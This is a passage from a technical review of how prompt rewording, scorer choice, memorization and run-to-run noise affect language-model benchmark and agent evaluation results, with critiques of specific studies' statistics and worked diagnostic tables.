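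Two of the paper's figures need correcting. It reports that Gemma 2's accuracy under the judge has a range of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.005, but 12 values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.035, even if the ten between the extremes all lie exactly halfway. A separate table also gives a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the range is probably wrong, and 0.017 would fit. For NarrativeQA, the correlation under the conventional scorer is 0.40 in the text but 0.59 in the table. Both are lower than the correlation under the judge, which is 0.87.

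### How much of the sensitivity is an artifact

Hua and colleagues attribute their results to rigid scorers that reject correct answers in unexpected wording. This explanation fits NarrativeQA, where "Fifty years" earns only half credit if the key says "50 years". It doesn't fit the multiple-choice results, because the conventional scorer used option probabilities and had no written answer to reject, whereas the judge marked what the models wrote. The fall from 0.28 to 0.005 is good evidence against using option probabilities to compare templates, but it doesn't show how many correct responses a parser would have missed.

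The rankings are also less stable than they appear in the last column of the table. On ARC-Challenge, the three closed models scored higher on average than all four open ones, so including the closed models makes much of the order easy to reproduce. Among the four open models alone, the correlation on GPQA Diamond was only 0.50 even with the judge. With only four models, though, swapping two adjacent ones lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8.

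The judge wasn't perfectly consistent either. When Gemini marked its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.020, compared with 0.005 when GPT-4o mini marked them.

The human labels are the best test of the conclusion. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness varied across templates for 27% of questions. The share was 12% on SimpleQA, 32% on MATH and 48% on GPQA Diamond. Average scores on MATH were stable, so changes from right to wrong must have largely offset changes from wrong to right.

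A question counts toward the 27% if even one of its 12 results differs from the rest, so fewer answers change between any two templates. If one template differs from the other 11, the marks conflict in 11 of the 66 possible pairs, or one-sixth. On average, then, at least 4.5% of marks (one-sixth of 27%) differ between two templates. The agreement statistic that Hua and colleagues report, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, implies a maximum of about 9%. They didn't rerun unchanged prompts as a control, so ordinary variation may account for some of these differences.

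"Largely an artifact" therefore fairly describes the swings in average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, but it is too strong for individual answers. It also can't extend to typos, padding or other character noise, because none of the templates included them.

Romanou and colleagues tested such edits, but some of their scoring is open to the same objection. They used option probabilities for the open models and asked the commercial models for a single letter. The paper also contains a second set of results for the open models, in which Qwen3 32B scores 81.5% on the unedited questions, compared with 54.8% in the first. The second set appears to come from letting the models reason first and then extracting a letter from a tag.

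Comparing the two sets gives a rough check on the scorer. Averaged over all the word-level edits, the six open models lost 1.6 to 4.3 points with option probabilities and 2.5 to 5.8 points in the second set, so the losses are hard to attribute to one scoring method. Under padding, however, Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.4 points with option probabilities but 9.5 in the second set, so option probabilities gave the steadier result there. The larger loss might include correct answers that the model failed to put in the tag, but only rereading the responses could show whether it does.

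### Scoring the same responses twice

Testers should save every response in full and score the saved responses with two scorers, such as a strict parser and a judge. This requires no further runs of the model under test. A tester who used option probabilities has no responses to rescore and has to rerun the model to generate them. Here is an invented result for 200 questions.

| Scorer | Original prompts right | Transformed prompts right | Delta |
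|---|---|---|---|
| Strict parser | 156 | 126 | −15 points |
| Judge | 162 | 158 | −2 points |

The parser seems to have caused 13 points of the 15-point drop, unless the judge is accepting wrong answers to the transformed prompts. To check this, a person should mark a sample of the responses on which the two scorers disagree, and some on which they agree, since both scorers can make the same mistake. It helps to hide which responses came from transformed prompts, but the person needs to see the options as the model saw them, because an answer such as "(2)" can't be marked without the numbered list.

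The tester should count each scorer's errors separately for original and transformed prompts, because a difference between the two error rates distorts the delta. A small sample can miss such a difference. If a check of 100 randomly chosen responses finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which is larger than the judge's delta of 2 points. If the tester then repairs the parser, they should rescore the responses to both the original and the transformed prompts.

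The strict score is still worth reporting when other software will read the model's answers, because a correct answer that the software can't find is a failure for the user. However, it needs a different fix from a wrong answer.

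## When a model matches wording instead of the question

Even when the scorer reads every response correctly, a right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have memorized the answer from a copy of the test question in its training text, learned a shortcut, such as adding the numbers whenever a problem contains the word "altogether", or worked the problem out. The table shows what three imaginary models would do with one simple problem and three edited versions of it.

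| Question | Right answer | Remembers the answer | Adds when it sees "altogether" | Works it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has 3 apples and Omar has 5. How many do they have altogether? | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ana has 3 apples and Omar has 5. What is their combined total? | 8 | 8, if it recognizes the problem | A guess | 8 |
| Ana has 4 apples and Omar has 5. How many do they have altogether? | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
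| Ana and Omar have 8 apples altogether. Ana has 3. How many does Omar have? | 5 | 8 | 11 | 5 |

Only the "combined total" version preserves the original meaning. A wrong answer to it could mean that the model memorized the original item or used a shortcut, or simply that the new wording is harder or less common. For example, "How many pomes do the pair jointly possess?" has the same meaning, but many people would get it wrong.

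Testers who run a model themselves can look for shortcuts by masking one word at a time and measuring how much the prediction changes. Chen and Besenk used this and similar methods to choose which words to edit in their tests of small classifiers. They found 2.3 times as many failures that passed their filters as with unguided edits. Some of the classifiers relied too heavily on names, and others on formatting. An influential word isn't always a shortcut. A film review's rating should depend on words like "superb" but not on the director's name.

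### Synonyms and sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in vocabulary with changes in grammar. For the vocabulary changes, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the grammar changes, a parser found which rearrangements each sentence allowed, such as active to passive, and Llama made one of them while keeping the words.

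The researchers tested 23 models, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on three benchmarks, including SQuAD and AMEGA. SQuAD contains questions whose answers appear in a given passage, and AMEGA contains open-ended questions about medical cases. The table gives the average change in score.

| Benchmark | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | −7.72 points | −1.64 points |
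| SQuAD, word overlap with the right answer | −3.38 points | −2.72 points |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | −1.25 | −0.54 |

Replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the MMLU scores of 22 models. GPT-5 mini's score, for example, fell from 80.0% to 70.7%. The exception was the smallest model, which scored 13.3% on the original questions, so its score had little room to fall.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammar, but their own example suggests that rewording may instead have made the questions harder. The example asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. Despite an instruction to preserve technical terms, Llama changed the right answer, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong one, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The originals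 are names of theories, and a psychology student who knew both might hesitate over the new versions.

Some of the 7.72-point loss therefore probably comes from the edited text being rarer or no longer equivalent to the original. The smaller loss on SQuAD fits this explanation, because the researchers kept the answer in the passage unchanged. The two kinds of edit also differ in strength, since one introduces new words throughout the question and its options while the other only rearranges existing words.

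Larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Kostić and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are less robust on this task, but smaller models started with lower scores and so had fewer points to lose. The Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters lost 7.0, 8.1 and 9.3 points, about 12% of the original score in each case. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

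An edit can substantially lower every model's score without changing how the models compare. Replacing words with synonyms hardly changed the models' ranking on MMLU (Kendall's tau was 0.98). On SQuAD and AMEGA, tau was between 0.87 and 0.93.

### Fluent edits and letter noise

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of edits, with 17 types from misspellings to Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore. GPT-4o wrote about 100 edited items for each type of edit and task. On four classification tasks, crowdworkers rejected faulty edits and then labeled the edited items without seeing the original labels, so the answer key changed whenever an edit had changed the right answer. The researchers checked the mathematics and instruction-following items themselves.

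They tested three small models trained for each classification task (BERT, GPT-2 and T5), along with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Only the last five models did the mathematics and instruction-following tasks. The score is the percentage of items whose mark changed in either direction, except for named entities, where it is the average change in each item's score. The table gives the average over the models.

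| Task | Misspelling | Capitals | Passive voice | Casual style | Singlish | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 19.1 |
| Contradictions in dialogue | 4.5 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 11.1 | 30.0 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 5.5 | 7.6 | 26.2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 24.4 |
| Finding named entities | 5.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| School mathematics | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
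| Following instructions | 5.8 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

Fluent changes in voice, style and dialect affected more answers than misspellings did on every task. The study's summary table exaggerates the difference, giving 2.9% for misspellings and 11.3% for casual style, because it averages the two edits over different sets of tasks that share only mathematics. Over all six tasks, the averages are about 4% and 9%. Capitals matter more for named entities because they help a model recognize a name.

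Typos can still be harmful. Otmakhova and colleagues kept their misspellings minimal, while casual style and Singlish can alter a whole sentence. Zhu and colleagues put typos in 10% of the words and found much larger losses. The score also measures any change in performance, including improvement. Replacing names with ones from less represented regions had the largest effect on finding named entities, 25.8%, but mostly made the names easier to find.

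Random variation probably also explains some of the changes. The study ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 1 and the other large models at temperature 0, and it did not rerun the original prompts. On named entities, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 8% and 15% for every edit except the change of region. Such similar scores across unrelated edits look more like noise than sensitivity to wording, so they are weak evidence for the study's claim that reasoning models are less robust on this task.

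### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 new versions of each. They also made harder versions by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. Adding a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and then adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18.

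These are new problems rather than transformed copies, because the answer changes and the longer versions take more steps. A lower score could mean that the model had memorized the originals or that the new problems are harder. The table gives the accuracy of four of the 25 models, in percent.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
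| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) objected to the statistics. The analysis treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, but a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they didn't think extensive statistical testing added much, but conceded that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions.

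Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, letting difficulty vary by template, and found a significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, as measured by the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. A problem containing 8 and 20 scores 2.2, and one containing 80 and 200 scores 4.2. Adjusting for number size made the change insignificant in four of the eight models.

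Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was an unlikely cause, since Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But if a solution takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting all four right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. That would account for about 2 of the nearly 8 points that Gemma lost.

Długosz and colleagues also had the eight models write Python code, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop had persisted when they changed only the wording of the worked examples, but it was no longer significant with code, which suggests that weak arithmetic was the cause. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they found was patterns learned from training data, though they couldn't rule out extreme sensitivity to the prompt format. The models were all old and had fewer than 30 billion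 parameters. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of several points may not be statistically significant.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

Adding a clause that was meant to be irrelevant caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, five of them "a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The clause doesn't change the answer, but the solver also has to decide whether it matters.

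*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that the models often guessed reasonably that the extra information mattered. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released these problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 judged the added clause to be irrelevant in only 117 of them. One rejected clause stated that a review had changed three of a basketball player's shots from three points to two, which could well change the total.

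On the full set of 945 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the original drop. On the filtered problems, they lost 0 to 2 points, which was not statistically significant. A second model used as a judge kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the losses were still not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop, and it agrees with Golsefid's finding that irrelevant sentences barely affected the strongest models. However, a language model filtered the problems, and it may have rejected some clauses because they would have misled it too. People would need to solve the rejected problems to settle this. Ambiguity also can't explain every original error. One problem gives current prices, mentions that they were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now, but o1-preview used last year's prices.

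### Edits that change the solution method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of new numbers separately from the effect of needing a new method. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark in two ways. The simple edit left the original method usable, while the hard edit changed as little text as possible but made that method fail. Both edits changed the answer, so the edited versions are also new problems.

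The simple edits are the more useful test of memorization here. Developers often train on MATH's published training set but are supposed to leave out its test set. If the edits only made the problems harder, accuracy should fall by a similar amount on both sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training set, original | Training set, simple edit | Test set, original | Test set, simple edit |
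|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 |

MetaMath lost 25 points on problems from the training set and none on those from the test set, which is hard to explain without memorization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost similar amounts on both, which could mean that the new versions were harder or that the model had seen both sets. The groups contain only 164 and 115 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

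The hard edits lowered every model's score; o1-mini's fell from 94.3% to 78.5%. But the researchers designed these edits to require more advanced mathematics, so the drop alone is weak evidence of memorization. The wrong answers are better evidence. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which divides the probability by three and gives 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

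Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorization. These samples are too small to compare the models reliably. Giving a model the original problem and its solution as a worked example could make it more likely to repeat the old method.

### Keeping the old answer

A model that always repeats a familiar answer would get a perfect score on a test of paraphrases. Detecting such a model requires edits that should change the answer. In one of FLUKE's mathematics problems, a class has 12 girls and 12 boys, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys play on the school's teams, and the question is how many students don't. The answer is 17. If the problem instead says that a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on the teams, the answer is 7, but a model that overlooks the "not" will still output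 17.

Negation changed the marks on 15% to 18% of mathematics problems for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, on 9% for DeepSeek-R1 and on 7% for GPT-5. Otmakhova and colleagues see this as a sign of memorization, but their score includes every changed mark, whatever the wrong answer was. A tester needs to count how often the model gives the answer to the original problem.

*ReverseMath* (2026) tests models on problems rewritten to ask for a different quantity. In one case, the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model calculated −1, rejected it because a length can't be negative, and wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20. That expression equals 99, so the 20 probably came from the original problem. Models repeated original answers more often on older benchmarks, which is consistent with memorization. Some matches may still be coincidences, especially when the answers are small whole numbers.

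*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, shows the model examples of the new rules, and counts answers that would be right under the ordinary rules. Even the stronger models gave such answers more often than chance would predict. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar failure in eleven models, which repeated the solutions to well-known puzzles after small changes had made those solutions wrong.

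Removing the question gives less certain evidence. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) found that some models still gave the expected answer, with the same reasoning as before. This could be memorization, but the missing question can also be easy to infer. If a problem lists what Ana bought and what each item cost, the question is probably about the total.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both paraphrases and edits that change a question's meaning. A model that reasons should keep its answer when the question is only paraphrased and change it when the meaning changes. A model that relies on memory may instead fail on the paraphrase and repeat the old answer to the altered question.

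*MemoReason* (2026) replaces real people, places and other details in documents with fictitious ones and asks questions that require reasoning about the text. When the replacement changed the right answer, all nine models did significantly worse than on the real documents. When the answer stayed the same, only three did, and the change ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Unfamiliar names alone therefore seem to do little harm. The models may have relied on what they already knew about the real subjects, but giving an unfamiliar name as the answer could also be harder.

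### Separating the three causes

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) cites earlier findings that models have difficulty with rare task formats and uncommon names, and treats this difficulty as a sign of memorization. But rare text could be harder even for a model that had memorized nothing, so a tester needs both published and fresh questions, each in usual and unusual wording.

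| Questions | Usual wording | Unusual wording | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published before the model's training | 90% | 78% | −12 points |
| Written afterward | 82% | 77% | −5 points |

The model can't have memorized the fresh questions, so their 5-point drop must have another cause. The extra 7-point drop on the published questions suggests memorization, provided that the two sets are equally difficult and the rewording is equally unusual in both. An older model trained on neither set can help check the difficulty, since it should score about the same on both if they are equally difficult. The test also needs plenty of questions. If each drop has a standard error of 2.5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.5, so 7 points would be barely significant.

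The 5-point drop could still come from a shortcut, because a cue such as "altogether" also works on fresh questions. To check, the tester can write two equally unusual versions of each question, one with the suspected cue and one without. If the model does worse only when the cue is missing, the unusual wording isn't the cause. The tester can then put the cue where it misleads, as in "Ana and Omar have 8 apples altogether", to see whether the model follows the word or the question.

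## Tracing a score drop to the stage that failed

Comparing published and fresh questions helps only if the model received the intended text and the scorer read the reply correctly. Between the tester's file and the final score, text passes through several parsing boundaries, where a system decides how to divide it, such as into tokens, into instructions and data, or into explanation and final answer. An edit can cause an error at any of these boundaries, and each stage has its own control.

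| Stage | What an edit can do there | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Input cleaning | Lose characters before the model runs | Log the exact text sent |
| Chat template | Change where a message starts or ends | Log the text after the template has wrapped it |
| Tokenizer | Break familiar words into unusual pieces | Log the tokens |
| Instructions and data | Make the question look like material to describe | Mark the question explicitly |
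| Reading | Make words or numbers hard to recover | Ask the model to restore the original |
| Solving | Disturb the reasoning | Supply the restored text |
| Answer parser | Change how the model writes its answer | Rescore the saved response |

### One prompt, stage by stage

Suppose a tester wraps the puzzle about Ana, Omar and Carl in a code fence. If the tester's own program strips Markdown before passing the text on, the model gets the plain puzzle, and a delta of zero is no evidence of robustness.

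Programs can also damage text at this point. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, point out that reversing a formula's characters can accidentally create a command. For example, the LaTeX code for a set, `\{a,b\}`, becomes `}\b,a{\` when reversed, and some programs treat `\b` as a backspace and delete the brace before it. The researchers inserted spaces to break up such combinations in both the original and transformed prompts. A log of the exact text sent would show both the missing fence and the missing brace.

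A chat template then wraps the message in markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Some templates trim spaces and line breaks from the ends of a message, which would undo a padding edit. With an open model, the tester can log the wrapped text and its tokens. Companies usually keep the templates of closed models private, but most report the number of input tokens, so the tester can at least check that the padded copy has more tokens than the original.

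A token log can show that an edit broke up a word, but not that the broken word caused the error. Reversing the damage is a stronger test. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of about three damaged tokens per problem with those of similar undamaged ones. Accuracy on the edited GSM8K problems rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on the clean ones. Reducing the model's attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy, in one case by 31 points, so the model was probably using the fragments to identify the words.

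The model also has to tell instructions from data. It might reply to the fenced puzzle with "This block contains a logic puzzle" instead of "Carl". The tester can check for this by adding a line outside the fence, such as "Answer the question inside the code fence." The original prompt needs a matching line, since the extra instruction might help with both versions. If the delta disappears, the model had misjudged what the fenced text was for. Letter substitution also garbles the instruction to reply with one name, so the control there is to substitute letters only in the puzzle.

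If the text arrived intact and the model tried to answer it, the tester next checks whether the model could read it. In a separate run, the tester asks the model to restore the text and compares the result with the original, especially the names, the numbers and words such as "not". *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this request needs careful wording. In the study's early attempts, the model changed undamaged words or refused to restore text it judged inappropriate. The final prompt tells the model to recover the text without answering or judging it.

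A model that can restore the text when asked may not do so while solving a problem. The tester should also run the edited prompt with the correct text added below it. Sending the correct text alone would only repeat the original prompt. If accuracy returns to its original level, the model can solve the problem but had trouble reading the edited text. If accuracy stays low, the edited copy may be distracting the model or disturbing its reasoning in some other way.

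A right answer doesn't prove that the model recovered the original text, because it may have reached the answer in another way. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes this point about prompts with deleted words or changed numbers. In the small models it examines, internal states differ between inputs that the model repaired and those it didn't.

Looking inside a model doesn't always locate the fault, though. Like the repairs Zhu and colleagues tried inside models, the activation patching in *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) copies values from the run on the original prompt into the run on the edited one. Its recovery rate was 71.7% for Llama 3, 5.0% for Mistral and zero for Qwen.

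Logging and rescoring need no further runs of the model, so they should come first.

### A matrix with four outcomes

Marking every response only right or wrong hides much of the evidence about which stage failed. Testers should instead record four outcomes: correct, wrong, refused, and unreadable, which means that the scorer found neither an answer nor a refusal. Recording refusals separately would have kept Claude's refusals on encoded problems from looking like mathematical errors. Testers should also record why each response ended, since one that hit the token limit may be unreadable only because it was cut off before the answer.

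Here are invented results for 100 items.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Code fence | 70 | 13 | 1 | 16 |
| Letter substitution | 61 | 33 | 4 | 2 |
| Reordered sentences | 74 | 22 | 0 | 4 |

With the fence, correct answers fall by 12 and unreadable responses rise by 12, which suggests that the answer parser failed. Letter substitution produces 19 more wrong answers and fewer unreadable responses, so the failure is probably in reading or solving. Reordering moves a net eight items from correct to wrong and leaves the other columns unchanged. Every sentence is still readable, so the failure is most likely in solving, unless the new order changed the right answer.

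These totals only suggest a cause, because very different changes to individual items can produce the same totals. Each column below gives exactly the totals in the code fence row.

| Original outcome → fenced outcome | Parser mostly at fault | Model mostly at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Correct → correct | 69 | 68 |
| Correct → wrong | 0 | 12 |
| Correct → refused | 1 | 1 |
| Correct → unreadable | 12 | 1 |
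| Wrong → correct | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 13 | 1 |
| Wrong → unreadable | 0 | 12 |
| Unreadable → correct | 0 | 1 |
| Unreadable → unreadable | 4 | 3 |

In the middle column, 12 correct answers became unreadable, and a better parser might recover them. In the right-hand column, 12 correct answers became wrong, and most of the unreadable responses are to questions the model had already got wrong, so a better parser would recover little.

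Even the middle column doesn't prove that the parser is at fault, because an unreadable response may contain no answer. Suppose a person checks the responses the parser couldn't read and finds the right answer in 14 of the 16 from fenced prompts and three of the four from original prompts. The scores become 84 and 85, and the delta shrinks from −12 points to −1. Most of the apparent sensitivity then came from the scorer, as Hua and colleagues found on ARC-Challenge. If most of the 16 had instead described the puzzle without answering it, the tester should try marking the question explicitly.

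For letter substitution, suppose that 20 items went from correct to wrong. The tester runs these 20 again in four ways.

| Prompt | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original, run again | 18 |
| Letter substitution, run again | 3 |
| Letter substitution, asking the model to restore the text first | 11 |
| Letter substitution, with the correct text supplied below | 17 |

With the correct text available, the model does almost as well as on the originals, so it can solve these problems but has trouble reading the altered text. Asking it to restore the text first also helps, which suggests that it could often decode the text but didn't do so unprompted. The two plain reruns are necessary because the tester picked items that had gone from right to wrong, and some will change back by chance. If the budget allows, it is better to run all 100 items under each control.

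For the reordered sentences, the tester first needs a paired test to check whether the drop is real. The drop of eight items would be significant with 10 broken and 2 repaired items (p ≈ 0.04) but not with 20 and 12 (p ≈ 0.22). If the drop is real, the tester can add the sentences in their original order below the shuffled ones and see whether accuracy recovers.

### Agents and repeated clean runs

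An agent works in steps. It might search the web, read the results, and use them to choose its next search. Each result becomes part of the next prompt, so a tester can transform a tool result or an intermediate query as well as the user's request.

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite user messages or tool results, and tested 24 models four times on each task. Performance fell by 20.8% on average. Edited tool results did more harm than edited user messages. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 56% to 50% with edited messages but to 30% with edited tool results. Edits in the middle of a run usually did more harm than earlier or later ones. Some edits made a tool fail or return false information, so these losses aren't comparable with those from typos. The researchers also tuned the rewriting prompt to hurt a strong agent, which makes the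 edits harsher than ordinary noise.

Agents' scores also vary substantially between runs when the prompts are unchanged. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models with two agent programs, running each configuration ten times. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation.

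In one of their examples, two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same problem at temperature zero produced identical text for 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code." The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the problem. If the tester had changed a comma in the second prompt, they could easily have credited the comma with the success.

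Such reversals are common. On unedited problems, one agent in the study solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its results were mixed on about 37%.

Assuming normally distributed scores, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

runs = 15.7 × (standard deviation/difference)².

With the study's typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points at the 5% level. Detecting a 1-point difference with the same probability takes 36 runs of each.

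*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against borrowing a standard deviation from another model or set of tasks, since it depends on both. Repeating only the clean runs is a compromise that requires fewer runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) runs each baseline three times and compares most of its modified agents, which ran once, with the resulting spread. This assumes that the modified agents vary about as much as the originals, which the study checks by repeating nine of the modified set-ups.

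The scorer can also add noise, which *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measures by having a judge model score the same saved runs three times. The standard deviation was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6, close to the 1.21 and 0.70 from rerunning the whole agent. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) repeats both the clean and the edited runs, and its human evaluators don't know which version they are reading.

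### AgentPerturb

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) edits four kinds of information that an agent receives: the user's request, the procedures it should follow, the earlier conversation, and the descriptions of its tools. Each edit removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant, or introduces an error. The four kinds of information and three kinds of edit make 12 families. In a programming task, an edit might leave an obsolete review procedure beside the current one, or list a tool as `search-code` when its real name is `search_code`.

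The researchers tested ten frontier models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers work with common software and marks each task right or wrong. For each family of edits, a language model wrote one edited copy of each task, and another model checked that the goal was unchanged and that the agent could still reach it. Each model had 25 clean runs and 300 edited runs on each benchmark.

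| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, edited | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
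| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

The average relative loss was 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. (One figure looks wrong. A single pass over 25 right-or-wrong tasks gives scores in steps of 4 points, so GPT-5.6-Sol can't have scored 34.0.)

The comparison is weak because each clean task ran only once. All 12 edited copies of a task are compared with that one result, so a lucky clean run makes every family of edits look harmful. If these tasks vary as much as those in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of a clean score over 25 tasks would be about 6.7 points, which is √20 times the figure for 500 tasks. That is as large as the average loss on Toolathlon, 6.6 points.

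Chance is still a poor explanation for the overall result, since all ten models lost accuracy on both benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41-point loss is too large to attribute to chance. But Kimi-K3's true loss on APEX-Agents could easily be larger than the 1 point measured, and the ranking of the models by robustness is unreliable.

The most harmful edits differed between the benchmarks. For the five models with detailed results, removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage on Toolathlon. The agent then had to ask for the missing information, so these edits tested whether it would. On APEX-Agents, irrelevant additions did the most harm of the three edit types, and edits to procedures did the most harm of the four targets.

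Xu and colleagues also report that rewriting a tool's description hurt Hunyuan-3-High's performance about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. They suggest this is because a false description causes no error message to alert the agent. This is plausible, but the counts are small. Rewriting descriptions led to a net loss of four successes in 19 tests, compared with one in 19 for removing a tool and one in 23 for adding one.

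Their reading of individual runs is more useful for diagnosis. In one task, an agent had to calculate the value that an acquisition would add:

(buyer's multiple − purchase multiple) × target's earnings = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6.

The edit deleted the buyer's multiple, 17.1, from notes in the earlier conversation, but a slide deck available to the agent still contained it twice. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, calculated 4.5 × 466 and reported 2,097. It didn't look for the missing multiple or ask the user for it. The arithmetic was right, so the agent failed at the stage of gathering the inputs.

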